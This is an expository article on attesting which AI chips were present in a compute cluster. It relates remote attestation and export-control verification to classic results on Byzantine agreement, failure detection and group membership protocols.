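# Group membership and Byzantine fault tolerance in the attestation of AI chips

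## What it means to attest which chips were in a cluster

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, which companies connect with fast links to form a cluster. The cluster's operator, meaning whoever owns or runs it, controls the electricity, the host computers that the accelerators plug into, and the network that carries every message in or out.

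Recent accelerators hold a secret key and can use it to sign statements about themselves. A remote party can check the signature to confirm that the chip is genuine and learn which firmware it runs. This is called remote attestation, and it deals with one chip at a time. Attesting a cluster means establishing which chips were in it during a given period. The result is a presence list, and most of the difficulty concerns chips from which no signature arrives. Computer scientists have studied closely related problems since 1980 as agreement, group membership and fault tolerance.

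*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) gives two reasons for attesting which chips were in a cluster. Hardware methods for checking what a cluster computed usually depend on knowing which chips took part in the job, and a government that restricts chip exports wants to know whether buyers are complying with the terms. The paper leaves open how remote attestation could work for a machine assembled from separate pools of hardware or from different kinds of devices.

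Paper records and site visits help establish which chips are in a cluster, but people can stage a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines they had already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest serial numbers as a first screen and cryptographic attestation of a powered-on chip as the stronger check. American legislators have mostly asked about location. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track where exported chips are, was one of three chip-security bills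 under consideration in November 2026 for the Senate's annual defence bill. But knowing where chips are doesn't establish which cluster they belong to, because a thousand chips in the permitted country could form one cluster or ten.

### One chip, one signature

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. The device is the attester. A verifier appraises the evidence the device sends, and a relying party acts on the verifier's result. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to produce trustworthy evidence.

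An attestation starts when the verifier sends the chip a random number, called a nonce. A small trusted part of the chip, the attestation engine, puts the nonce into a report with hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the firmware and settings, and signs the report with a key that the rest of the machine cannot read. When the report comes back through the host and the network, the verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the hashes match approved values. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) describes this challenge-response exchange as the common pattern. The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an operator could record one valid report, sell the chip, and keep presenting the same report.

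*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how a verifier checks that the signature from an NVIDIA H100 is genuine. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses on the chip. That key certifies a second key, which signs the reports. Five certificates connect the signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy, since a compromised driver might have supplied a false one. It then asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. The verifier requests the report only after the chain passes. The report holds 64 records, and the verifier compares the hashes in them with reference values from another NVIDIA service. A verifier that accepts an H100's signature is therefore trusting NVIDIA about the key, revocation and what counts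 as good firmware.

If the verifier sends a nonce at time s and receives the answer at time r, the engine signed the report between s and r. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the device's state may change immediately afterwards, and that the values in a report may be much older than the signature, as when a device measures its firmware at boot and reports it hours later. Repeating the challenge limits how long a chip can be absent between valid answers. If the verifier sends a nonce every Δ seconds and accepts answers for d seconds, the chip may sign one report at the start of its window and the next at the end, so it could be absent for almost Δ + d seconds in between. With hourly challenges and a ten-second limit, that is just under an hour and ten seconds.

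The signature also doesn't show where the chip is. An operator can forward the nonce to a chip in another building, and the answer will look the same. Reuel and colleagues mention several possible remedies: timing the replies against trusted servers, setting a computing task so large that only many chips on one site could finish it in time, or having the chips attest to one another. Agreement theory does not solve this problem and applies only after such a test has tied the answer to the cluster.

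With thousands of chips, separate nonces become a burden because the verifier has to remember each one. Birkholz and colleagues describe an alternative in which a distributor periodically sends all parties the same epoch identifier, and each device includes the latest one in its report. The verifier can then tell less precisely how recent a report is. Identifiers reach different parties at different times, so it has to accept the last few, and more of them when network delays are longer. A 2026 draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* sets out formats for these identifiers.

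### What a presence list has to satisfy

Write R for the register of known chips, that is, of identity keys that a manufacturer has certified. Let T be the period in question, P the set of chips in R that were in the cluster at some moment of T, and L the presence list. The list should meet four requirements:

1. Soundness: no absent chip is on it, so L ⊆ P.
2. Completeness: no present chip is missing from it, so P ⊆ L.
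3. Freshness: behind every entry there is a signature over a nonce that a verifier issued during T, and the answer arrived before T ended.
4. Agreement: everyone who relies on the list has the same L.

Because the definition requires presence only "at some moment" during T, a single fresh answer can prove an entry. If it required presence throughout T, no finite number of signatures would be enough, because of the gaps between challenges described above. Anyone who needs finer time resolution can shorten T and issue more challenges.

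Agreement has to be a separate requirement in practice, even though soundness and completeness together imply it, since two lists that both equal P also equal each other. Verifiers cannot observe P and see only the chips' answers. An answer is evidence that a chip belongs on the list, but no chip signs a statement that it was absent. Nothing therefore certifies that a list is complete, and when lists are incomplete, different parties' lists may omit different chips.

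The scheme cannot detect a chip that is missing from the register R. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, keep a central registry of chips and their owners, but they concede that tracking re-exports from third countries would require cooperation that may not be available. They also note that a registered chip may fail to answer a challenge because it is in transit or in a warehouse. A cluster's membership also changes as chips are replaced. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100 chips would have one replacement roughly every two years, and a cluster of 100,000 would have more than one a day.

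In what Birkholz and colleagues call a composite device, one component reports for all the rest. In a large router, for instance, a main slot collects the signed evidence of the other slots and passes it to the verifier. If one of the operator's host computers did this for a cluster, the report would still be sound, because the host cannot forge the chips' signatures, but completeness would no longer be guaranteed, because the host could leave some chips out.

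### When no answer comes

Suppose a cluster has 100 chips, c1 to c100, with one operator and three verifiers, A, B and C. The verifiers might be a government agency, the exporter and an accredited auditor, the parties Avellar and Grunewald have in mind for such work, or they might be three governments that do not trust one another. In some round, 97 chips answer. Chip c98 has burnt out. Chip c99 works, but its answer is stuck in a congested network. The operator has blocked c100's answer to use that chip for a job it does not want to declare. The verifiers receive no answer in any of the three cases, so they cannot tell them apart.

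Fischer, Lynch and Paterson noted in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that where messages can take arbitrarily long and nobody has a synchronized clock, one computer cannot tell whether another has died or is only running very slowly. Attestation adds the possibility that an answer was blocked, because somebody with an interest in the result runs the network. Papers also differ on whether "prover" means the device or its operator. Banks and colleagues use it for the device, while *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) uses it for the operator, who has to satisfy an auditor. A presence list involves both, and the chip may be honest when the operator is not.

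Banks and colleagues report that most attestation protocols assume a device that does not respond is compromised. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's threat model does not cover availability, so its design treats detaching a GPU as a denial of service and does not try to prevent it. That is reasonable when the purpose is to protect data, because a silent chip receives no secrets and an attacker gains nothing by silencing it. But when the purpose is to list which chips are present, an operator who wants to hide a chip can keep it off the list by silencing it, if the verifiers treat silence as absence.

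Treating a missing response as evidence of cheating can lead to false accusations. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from an industry standards body, warns that some machines will fail in any large deployment, and that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned.

Theorists classify faults by behaviour, not motive. A member has a crash fault when it stops and sends nothing more. It has an omission fault when some messages it should send or receive don't get through but others do. A member with a Byzantine fault behaves arbitrarily, which includes lying and colluding with others. Telling two parties different things about the same matter is called equivocation. Each class includes the one before it, since a crash omits every message from some moment on, and a Byzantine member can also omit messages. Chip c98 has crashed.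 Chip c100 shows an omission fault, although its attestation engine worked correctly and the operator dropped the result. A bad cable would produce the same fault, but an operator can choose which chip goes missing and when.

Whether c99 is faulty depends on what one assumes about time. In a synchronous system, every message arrives within a known bound. Suppose the bound is 50 milliseconds each way and signing takes at most 200. After 300 milliseconds of silence, the verifier can rule out slowness, and c99's late answer counts as a fault because it broke the bound. An asynchronous system has no bound, so the verifier can never rule out slowness. Under partial synchrony, a bound holds only from some unknown time on, so a verifier with a deadline may suspect healthy chips for a while, and nobody can say in advance when the mistakes will stop. A good deadline separates the slow chip from the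 other two, but none of these models lets the verifier tell the dead chip from the one whose answer the operator withholds. Any bound is also an assumption about a network that the operator largely runs.

The theory also distinguishes safety from liveness. A safety property means that something bad never happens, for example that two verifiers never accept different lists. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, for example that a verifier publishes a list. Safety alone is easy to achieve, because an algorithm can avoid a bad decision if it "can just not decide", as Harvard SEAS's lecture notes *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* put it. Similarly, a verifier who never publishes a list never publishes a false one. Soundness, freshness and agreement are safety properties. Completeness is a safety property if every published list must contain every present chip,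 in which case one omission violates it permanently. It is a liveness property if each present chip need only appear on some list eventually. The liveness version is much easier to achieve, but much less useful to someone who wants to know which chips were in the cluster at a particular time.

### Whose agreement counts

In a variation on the 100-chip example, chip c99's answer reaches A just before the deadline but reaches B and C just after it. The operator lets c100 answer only C. A now lists 98 chips, B lists 97, and C lists 98, though not the same 98 as A. Nobody has forged a signature, and all three verifiers have followed the rules.

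Each verifier's deadline acts as a failure detector, a component that reports which others it suspects have failed and may be wrong. Schiper's *Failure Detection vs Group Membership in Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* explains that failure detectors give inconsistent information about which processes are up, while group membership gives consistent information. Making the information consistent requires a protocol among the parties who hold the lists.

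Schiper and Toueg, in *From Set Membership to Group Membership*, argued that most earlier work had conflated finding out which computers are up with agreeing on the successive values of a set. The second problem is the same whatever the set contains. Their examples include a mailing list and the unsold seats on a flight. The parties that agree on the set need not belong to it. Schiper and Toueg treat group membership as the special case where the set's elements come from among those parties.

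Attestation involves two sets that should be kept strictly separate. The attested set is what the list describes, here the 100 chips. The agreeing set is the parties whose copies of the list must match, here A, B and C. The theoretical limits on how many faults a system can survive apply to the agreeing set, where n is the number of parties that must agree and f is the number of them that may be faulty. If ten chips burn out, the list may be less complete, but n is still 3 and f is still 0. If one verifier is dishonest, f is 1, even if every chip works. If the chips kept the list among themselves, n would be 100 and the ten dead chips would count towards f. The limits on f, which theorists began to derive in 1980, therefore depend on who keeps the list, even when the hardware is the same.

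## The limits on agreement found between 1980 and 1988

In the late 1970s, SRI International, a research institute in California, was designing a fault-tolerant aircraft computer named SIFT. Its processors had to agree on the time, on sensor readings and on the results of diagnostic tests, and the designers at first assumed that simple majority votes would be enough. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) trace their results to the gradual discovery that they were not. Lamport recalled in a note on the paper that people had generally assumed until then that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. They can't if the faulty processor equivocates, for example by telling one healthy processor that its clock reads noon and the other that it reads one o'clock, because the two healthy processors then take majorities over different votes.

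Pease and colleagues called their goal interactive consistency. Each of n processors starts with a private value and has to compute a vector, a list with one entry per processor. All the non-faulty processors must end with the same vector, and the entry for each non-faulty processor must be its actual private value. The entry for a faulty processor can be anything, as long as the non-faulty processors agree on it. If the private value is a chip's fresh attestation report, the vector is close to a presence list that the chips keep themselves. But a chip whose messages the operator blocks counts as faulty, so the other chips can all leave its entry blank and satisfy the definition with an incomplete list.

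### Three parties and one liar

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) reduced the task to one sender at a time and presented it as a story. Lamport later wrote that his main reason for writing the paper was to give the problem its new name. In the story, generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends the lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Some of these officers, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the commander's order. Running the procedure n times, with each party as commander once, produces the whole vector.

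Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, one of the three is a traitor, and messages are unsigned, so a lieutenant can misreport what the commander said. In the first case, the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal lieutenant has to obey a loyal commander. In the second case, the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports its order to Lieutenant 1, who has now received the same messages as in the first case and therefore attacks. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2, who heard "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from Lieutenant 1, must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

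Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one. Pease and colleagues give the rigorous proof in the 1980 paper, showing that three parties cannot reach agreement even if they can exchange messages forever.

The same result rules out agreement in larger groups when a third of the parties are faulty. If an algorithm let 99 parties agree despite 33 traitors, three generals could each simulate 33 of the parties. A single traitor among the three would control only 33 simulated parties, which the algorithm can withstand, so the two loyal generals would reach agreement. Three generals can't do that when one is a traitor, so the algorithm for 99 parties can't exist. In general, without signatures, n parties can tolerate f traitors only if n is at least 3f + 1.

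Four parties are enough to tolerate one fault, and the procedure of Pease and colleagues takes two rounds. The parties first exchange their private values, and then each tells the others what it heard. Each party then has three reports of any other party q's value, one directly from q and one from each of the remaining two parties. It records the value that at least two reports share, or a blank if all three differ. If q is honest, at most one of the other parties is lying, so at least two reports are correct. If q is the liar, the other three accurately relay what q told them, so they all hold the same three reports and record the same result.

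For more faults, the parties also have to relay what others relayed to them, through f + 1 rounds. Lamport and colleagues count up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages for one commander's order. With 100 parties and 33 faults, that comes to about 10⁶⁵ messages, so the first general algorithm showed that agreement was possible but was not practical to use. *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) reduced the growth in the number of messages to the fifth power of n.

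Rough agreement has the same limit as exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues show that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal even if the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. The same argument would apply to parties that only want to agree roughly on a number one of them announces, such as a count of chips.

### What signatures change

The argument against three parties works because Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether the commander or Lieutenant 2 is lying. But three parties can survive one traitor if the commander signs every order and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature. A treacherous Lieutenant 2 then can't invent an order to retreat. If the commander signs one order to attack and another to retreat, the lieutenants show each other what they received, see that the commander is a traitor, and both follow a default they fixed beforehand.

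Attested chips already have keys for signing reports, but a voting protocol would need them to sign votes too. A chip could still sign two contradictory statements or withhold what others have signed. The proofs also cover the case where traitors share their keys.

A dishonest party can prevent agreement by withholding a message until the last round. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, describes a plausible two-round protocol that fails this way. In round 1, a leader signs a value and sends it to everyone, and in round 2 everyone forwards what they received. A dishonest leader can stay silent in round 1 and send a signed value to only one honest party in round 2. That party accepts the value but has no round left to forward it, while the other honest parties have received nothing and choose the default.

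Dolev and Strong's protocol, which authors usually cite by its 1983 journal version, removes the problem by making a message's validity depend on when it arrives:

1. In round 1, the leader signs a value and sends it to everyone.
2. In each round r, a party accepts a value only if it arrives with the signatures of r different parties, the leader's among them.
3. A party that accepts a value adds its own signature and sends the result to everyone in the next round. It does this for at most two values, since two values with the leader's signature already prove that the leader is faulty.
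4. After round f + 1, a party that has accepted exactly one value outputs it. A party that has accepted none, or more than one, outputs the default.

Suppose there are four parties and f is 2. The leader and X are dishonest, and Y and Z are honest. The leader sends its signed value only to X. If X adds a signature and sends the value to Y in round 2, Y accepts it because it has the two signatures required. Y then signs the value and forwards it to Z, who receives it in round 3 with three signatures and accepts it. If X waits until round 3 to send the value to Y, it has only two of the three signatures required, because only the two dishonest parties could have signed it. Y rejects it, and both honest parties output the default.

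The general proof is similar. If an honest party accepts a value before the last round, it can still add its signature and pass the value on. If it accepts a value in the last round, round f + 1, the value has f + 1 signatures, at least one of them from an honest party that has already sent the value to everybody. An honest leader signs only one value, and nobody can forge its signature on another, so every honest party outputs that value.

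The proof holds for any number of faults, f. Lamport and colleagues note that the problem is vacuous with fewer than f + 2 parties, since agreement needs at least two honest ones. Among 100 parties, the problem is therefore meaningful for up to 98 faults.

The time needed to reach agreement grows with f, the number of faulty parties. In Lamport and colleagues' protocol, a message with k signatures must arrive within k(μ + τ) of the start, where μ is the longest time a party needs to produce and deliver a message and τ is the largest difference between two honest clocks. With 200 milliseconds for signing, 50 for delivery and 50 for the clocks, a round lasts 0.3 seconds. Tolerating 49 faults takes 50 rounds, or 15 seconds, and tolerating 98 takes about 30 seconds. Dolev and Strong proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in f rounds or fewer, even if the faulty parties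 only fail to relay messages.

The traffic is a bigger burden than the time. With 100 parties and f at 49, each party may send two values to 99 others with up to 50 signatures on each, so broadcasting one leader's value can require sending nearly a million signatures. A whole vector needs a hundred such broadcasts. Much of the later research has tried to reduce this traffic. For example, *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (Dufay and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes a protocol that reaches agreement with ordinary signatures and communication that grows roughly as n to the power 2.3.

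### Why a vote needs an honest majority

Dufay and Wattenhofer also give the limit for signed agreement as f < n/2. This limit applies to a vote, in which each party has its own observation and, if all the honest parties observed the same thing, the result must match what they observed. Dolev–Strong works for any f because it is a broadcast, in which one known party supplies the value and its signature shows that it did.

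Suppose 100 parties vote on whether chip c99 was in the cluster. Fifty are honest and sign "present", and fifty are dishonest and sign "absent". If the fifty who sign "absent" are instead the honest ones, the signatures are identical. Any rule for counting them therefore gives the same result in both cases and must be wrong in one, because signatures prove who said what but not who is right.

Counting signatures works when n is at least 2f + 1. For example, if n is 100 and f is 49, any 50 matching signatures include at least one from an honest party, and at least 51 honest parties can supply them.

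A dishonest majority is also a problem for anyone who reads the result from outside. Decentralized Thoughts points out that a Dolev–Strong party cannot prove when it received a message. A value with two signatures is valid in round 2 and invalid in round 3, but a reader who sees the signatures a month later can't tell which round they arrived in. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, 2024) found that protocols can tolerate 99% dishonest participants only for observers who are always online and relay messages. If the observers only listen, or are sometimes offline, no protocol stays both safe and live once half the participants are dishonest.

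The argument about observers who only listen relies on a split-brain attack. A protocol that keeps working when 50 of 100 participants fall silent must let the other 50 convince an observer of a result on their own. If those 50 are dishonest, they can simulate two complete runs with different results and show each run to a different observer. A government that downloads a finished presence list is in the same position as these observers.

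A designer who cares more about false lists than about missing ones can trade liveness for safety by requiring more signatures. Sridhar and colleagues show that, in a synchronous network, a protocol that requires 80 of 100 signatures stays safe with up to 79 dishonest participants but stays live with at most 20. The drawback for a presence list is that the operator may prefer to have no list at all, and 21 silent participants would be enough to prevent one.

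### Agreement without a deadline

All the protocols described so far depend on a known bound on message delay. Fischer and colleagues showed in 1985 that without one, no deterministic protocol is guaranteed to reach a decision, even when the parties only have to choose between 0 and 1. This holds even if the network delivers every message exactly once, no party lies, and at most one party may crash.

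The proof assumes a scheduler that decides the order in which messages arrive. A state of the system is bivalent if the final decision could still be either 0 or 1, and the proof shows that the scheduler can keep the system bivalent forever.

Some starting state must be bivalent. If none were, the parties' initial values alone would fix the outcome. One set of initial values would lead to 0 and another to 1, and changing one party's value at a time would turn the first set into the second. At some step, changing the value of a single party, p, would flip the outcome. But if p crashes before sending anything, the other parties run identically from the starting states before and after that change and reach the same decision, which contradicts the assumption that the outcomes differ.

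The next step is to prove that the scheduler can deliver any waiting message, if necessary after some others, and still leave the outcome open. Suppose this fails for some message e addressed to p, so that delivering e always settles the outcome. Then there is a state in which delivering e immediately settles it as 0, but delivering another message e′ and then e settles it as 1. If e′ is for a different party, the two deliveries don't affect each other, so their order can't change the outcome. If e′ is also for p, suppose p falls silent. The others must eventually decide without it, because it may have crashed. But p may only be slow, and it may still receive e alone, which leads to 0, or e′ and then e, which leads to 1. One of these outcomes conflicts with what the others decided.

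The scheduler repeats this step forever, while giving every party its turn and eventually delivering every message. The parties never decide, even though none of them crashes, because they have to allow for a possible crash.

Fischer and colleagues showed that the parties can always decide if every crash happens before the protocol begins and a majority is alive, and they did not conclude that agreement is hopeless in practice. Among 100 parties, each would first wait to hear from 50 others. This would cover chips that had already burnt out when a vote started, but not a chip that fails during the vote.

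Randomness can also help parties reach agreement, because a scheduler can't predict future coin tosses. Michael Rabin's *Randomized Byzantine Generals* (1983) gives a protocol that reaches agreement in a small expected number of rounds, even in an asynchronous system. The protocols in *Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols* (Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues, 2001) tolerate Byzantine faults in up to one-third of the parties. They are designed for an adversary that controls the whole network, which fits a cluster's operator. These protocols make progress only as far as the adversary delivers messages, so an operator could stop a vote by unplugging the cables, but couldn't use the network to make honest parties accept different results.

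### Deadlines that hold eventually

Real networks usually behave better than Fischer and colleagues assumed, but rarely well enough to guarantee a fixed bound on message delay. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) studied the cases in between in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. In one version of partial synchrony, a known bound starts to hold at some unknown time, and in another, a bound always holds but the designer doesn't know it. They explain that the designer can't just guess a bound and treat every late party as faulty, because if the guess is too low, every party could soon count as faulty.

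In the protocols of "Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony" (1988), the parties take turns to lead. The leader proposes a value that at least n − f parties find acceptable, and each party that receives the proposal locks the value and tells the leader. A party gives up a lock only when it learns of an equally recent or later lock on a different value. When faults may be Byzantine, the leader decides after hearing of 2f + 1 locks. With 100 parties and f at 33, that is 67 locks, of which at least 34 belong to honest parties. A rival value would also need 67 parties to find it acceptable, but those 34 will not, which leaves at most 66.

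This count doesn't depend on time, so the protocol is safe however badly the network behaves. Timing affects only when the parties decide. In the version with signatures, all honest parties decide within 4(n + 1) rounds after the bound starts to hold, which is 404 rounds for 100 parties.

Dwork and colleagues also proved that no protocol can tolerate more faults than theirs. For crashes and omissions, the limit is n ≥ 2f + 1. Suppose 100 parties could tolerate 50 crashes. Then either half must be able to decide alone, in case the other half has crashed. Now suppose that no party has crashed, but one half starts with the value 0, the other half starts with 1, and all messages between them are delayed until both have decided. Each half acts as if the other has crashed, so the first decides 0 and the second decides 1.

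Agreement despite f Byzantine faults requires n ≥ 3f + 1 parties. Suppose a protocol could survive 33 Byzantine faults among 99 parties, divided into three groups of 33 named P, Q and R.

If everyone starts with 0 and R is dead, P and Q must decide without R, and they decide 0. If everyone starts with 1 and P is dead, Q and R must decide without P, and they decide 1. In a third case, all three groups are running. P starts with 0, R starts with 1, and the network delays every message between P and R. The parties in Q are dishonest. They behave towards P as if everyone had started with 0 and R were dead, and towards R as if everyone had started with 1 and P were dead, so P decides 0 and R decides 1.

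Signatures don't help, because Q signs both versions with its own keys. When P and R compare messages, they can prove that Q lied, but by then they have already decided. Later designs lower the limit by giving each machine a trusted component that prevents it from sending conflicting versions to different machines.

The overlap between groups also explains this limit. *SoK: Speedy Secure Finality* (2025) uses it in describing Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, a 1999 protocol in which any 2f + 1 parties can approve a decision, where f is the maximum number of faulty parties. With 100 parties and f = 33, any two groups of 67 share at least 34 members, so at least one honest party belongs to both and won't approve two conflicting results. The limit still applies to new designs. *Optimal Adaptive Multi-Valued Byzantine Agreement* (2026) makes agreement on long values more efficient, but its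 protocol for partial synchrony still tolerates fewer than n/3 faults.

### One hundred voting chips

Suppose the 100 chips in a cluster voted on which of them were present, and each signed a record of the reports it had received from the others. Every burnt-out or silenced chip would count towards f. Any chip whose voting software the operator had altered would have a Byzantine fault and would also count towards f.

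The limits cap the number of faulty chips but don't account for how likely that many faults are. In an aircraft computer, where processors usually fail for separate reasons, 34 failures out of 100 would be very unlikely. In a cluster, one operator controls every host, and whatever it can do to 33 chips it can probably do to all of them. Lamport and colleagues point out that agreement is impossible to guarantee when two loyal lieutenants can communicate only through traitors. Any two honest chips in a cluster could be in that position, because the operator also runs the network between them. The synchronous rows in the table therefore assume that the operator delivers messages on time.

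| Timing and faults | Requirement | Most faults with n = 100 | If the chips voted on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, crashes or omissions | any f | 98 | Any two healthy chips end with the same list, however many others fall silent. |
| Synchronous, Byzantine, no signatures | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 33 | With 34 lying chips, honest chips can end up with different lists. |
| Synchronous, Byzantine, signed broadcast | any f | 98 | Honest chips agree on what each chip declared about itself. A verifier who reads the list later can't rely on it once 50 chips lie. |
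| Synchronous, Byzantine, signed vote | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 49 | Fifty signatures on an entry include an honest one. Fifty lying chips could supply them all themselves. |
| Asynchronous, deterministic, crashes | impossible for f ≥ 1 | 0 | The vote may never end, even if every chip works. |
| Asynchronous, randomised, Byzantine | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 33 | The vote almost certainly ends if the operator delivers the messages. |
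| Partially synchronous, crashes or omissions | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 49 | An operator who silences 50 chips can prevent any list from appearing. |
| Partially synchronous, Byzantine, with or without signatures | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 33 | With 34 lying chips and some delayed messages, two groups of honest chips can accept different lists. |

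## Agreed membership lists and the problem of silent members, 1987 to 2001

The agreement protocols of the 1980s take the set of n parties as given. In a cluster that loses and gains chips every day, the parties also have to agree on who belongs to that set. Isis, a Cornell University toolkit for programs that run on many computers and have to survive the failure of some of them, provided this agreement as a separate service. Birman and Joseph's *Exploiting Virtual Synchrony in Distributed Systems* (1987) describes the toolkit's basic unit, the process group, a set of running programs that cooperate on one task. Each group message, failure and recovery appears to every member to happen at the same instant.

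The service creates this appearance with views, which are numbered lists of the group's members. When a member fails or joins, the service gives every remaining member a new view with a higher number, and each member installs it, meaning it replaces its old list. Programs then use the current view instead of estimating separately which members are alive.

Guesses about membership can lead to errors even when every program is correct. Ricciardi and Birman (1991), in *Using Process Groups to Implement Failure Detection in Asynchronous Environments*, point out that a server can follow its specification and still behave inconsistently with another server that has seen different members. Suppose five chips divide 100 batches of data equally, and chip c5 fails. If c1 still counts five members and takes batches 1 to 20, while c2 already counts four and takes batches 26 to 50, nobody processes batches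 21 to 25.

### Four properties of views

Isis had many successors, and their specifications were hard to compare. Chockler, Keidar and Vitenberg restated more than thirty of these specifications in a common notation in *Group Communication Specifications* (2001). Four properties in their survey matter most for a presence list. In the definitions of these properties, V.id is the number of a view V, and V.set is the set of its members.

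1. Self-inclusion: members install only views that contain them. If p installs V, then p ∈ V.set.
2. Local monotonicity: view numbers only go up. If p installs V′ after V, then V′.id > V.id.
3. Primary component: the official views form a single sequence V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on, and for every k, some member installs Vₖ₊₁ directly after Vₖ.
4. View synchrony: members that move together from one view to the next have received the same messages in the first. If p and q both install V′ directly after V, then M(p, V) = M(q, V), where M(p, V) is the set of messages that p received while V was its current view.

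The primary-component property matters when a network splits. If the link between {c1, c2, c3} and {c4, c5} breaks, each side may treat the other as dead. A service can keep the official views in one sequence by letting a side form the next view only if it has a majority of the current one. Chips c1, c2 and c3 then continue, while c4 and c5 are stuck in the old view until the link returns. Partitionable systems instead let both sides continue with separate lists. Schiper's *Practical Impact of Group Communication Theory*, a retrospective from 2003, describes it as a clear limitation of Isis that only the majority part of the network can make progress. That restriction is probably right for a presence list, since two official lists of the same cluster would defeat the purpose.

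All four are safety properties. A service that installed one view at the start and never changed it would satisfy them, so they are of little use without a requirement that views change in response to events.

### One silent chip out of five

Suppose view 7 is {c1, c2, c3, c4, c5}, chip c1 coordinates changes to the list, and c5 goes silent. The protocol of Ricciardi and Birman then runs as follows:

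1. Chip c3 waits for a message from c5 until a timeout expires. It marks c5 as faulty, stops accepting its messages and reports it to c1.
2. Chip c1 sends c2, c3 and c4 a message that proposes to exclude c5.
3. Those three chips stop accepting messages from c5 and acknowledge the proposal.
4. Chip c1 sends them a commit message. Everyone removes c5 and installs view 8, which is {c1, c2, c3, c4}.

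The change takes ten messages: one report, three proposals, three acknowledgements and three commits. If c4 also fails to acknowledge, c1 waits only until it suspects c4 as well. It then commits the removal of c5 and announces in the same message that it will remove c4 next, so view 9 needs no separate proposal. If the coordinator goes silent, the others need a longer, three-phase protocol to choose a new one and ensure that no two of them have different versions of view 8.

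View synchrony also requires the members, before installing view 8, to exchange any messages that some of them may have missed. Suppose the last message c5 sent was a signed attestation report, and only c2 received it. Chip c2 passes the report on, so all four chips leave view 7 with the same evidence that c5 was there. If nobody had received the report, all four would lack it, which also satisfies view synchrony.

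This procedure does not establish that c5 has failed. Ricciardi and Birman accept that, without a bound on delays, members can suspect a crash but never know of one. They therefore redefine a "correct" member as one that no member has perceived to have failed.

Their rules then make a suspicion permanent. If c3 suspects c5, one of the two has to leave the group. Members discard whatever a suspect sends afterwards. A removed member never returns as the same member, and if it recovers it has to join as a new one. (An attested chip keeps its identity key for life, so a list that followed this rule would have to record the key together with the number of times the chip has joined.)

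These rules are sensible for a replicated database, where the group mainly needs to keep running, but they suit a presence list less well. An operator who delays traffic on the single link from c5 to c3 can get c5 removed from every chip's list. The other chips then discard c5's valid, signed answer when it arrives a moment later.

### A protocol for known delays

If message delays have a known bound, a membership service can give firm guarantees. *Reaching Agreement on Processor Group Membership in Synchronous Distributed Systems* (Cristian, 1991) specified a service with two time limits. A new member that stays healthy enters a view within J seconds, and a failed member drops out of the survivors' views within D seconds.

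Without the time limits, members could agree perfectly by always listing every machine in existence, which would be useless. Always holding an empty list would be equally useless, but self-inclusion already rules that out.

Cristian's first protocol uses atomic broadcast, a way of sending a message so that either every working member receives it within a fixed time, written Δ, or none does. It has four steps:

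1. A member that starts up broadcasts a "new group" message that names a time V.
2. Every working member responds by broadcasting "present" for time V.
3. At time V + Δ, all working members hold the same set of "present" messages. The senders of those messages make up the new view, and V is its number.
4. Every π seconds after that, the members broadcast "present" again. If somebody in the view is missing, all the survivors find out at the same clock time and install a view without the missing member.

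Detection takes longest when a member fails just after broadcasting "present". The others can't notice until the next check, π seconds later, and then have to wait up to Δ seconds for the broadcasts. If a computer may also start a scheduled task up to σ seconds late, the limit is D = π + Δ + 2σ for removing a failed member and J = 2Δ for admitting a new one. With a check every 10 seconds, broadcasts that take up to 2 seconds and scheduling delays of up to 0.05 seconds, the survivors drop a failed chip within 12.1 seconds and admit a new one within 4.

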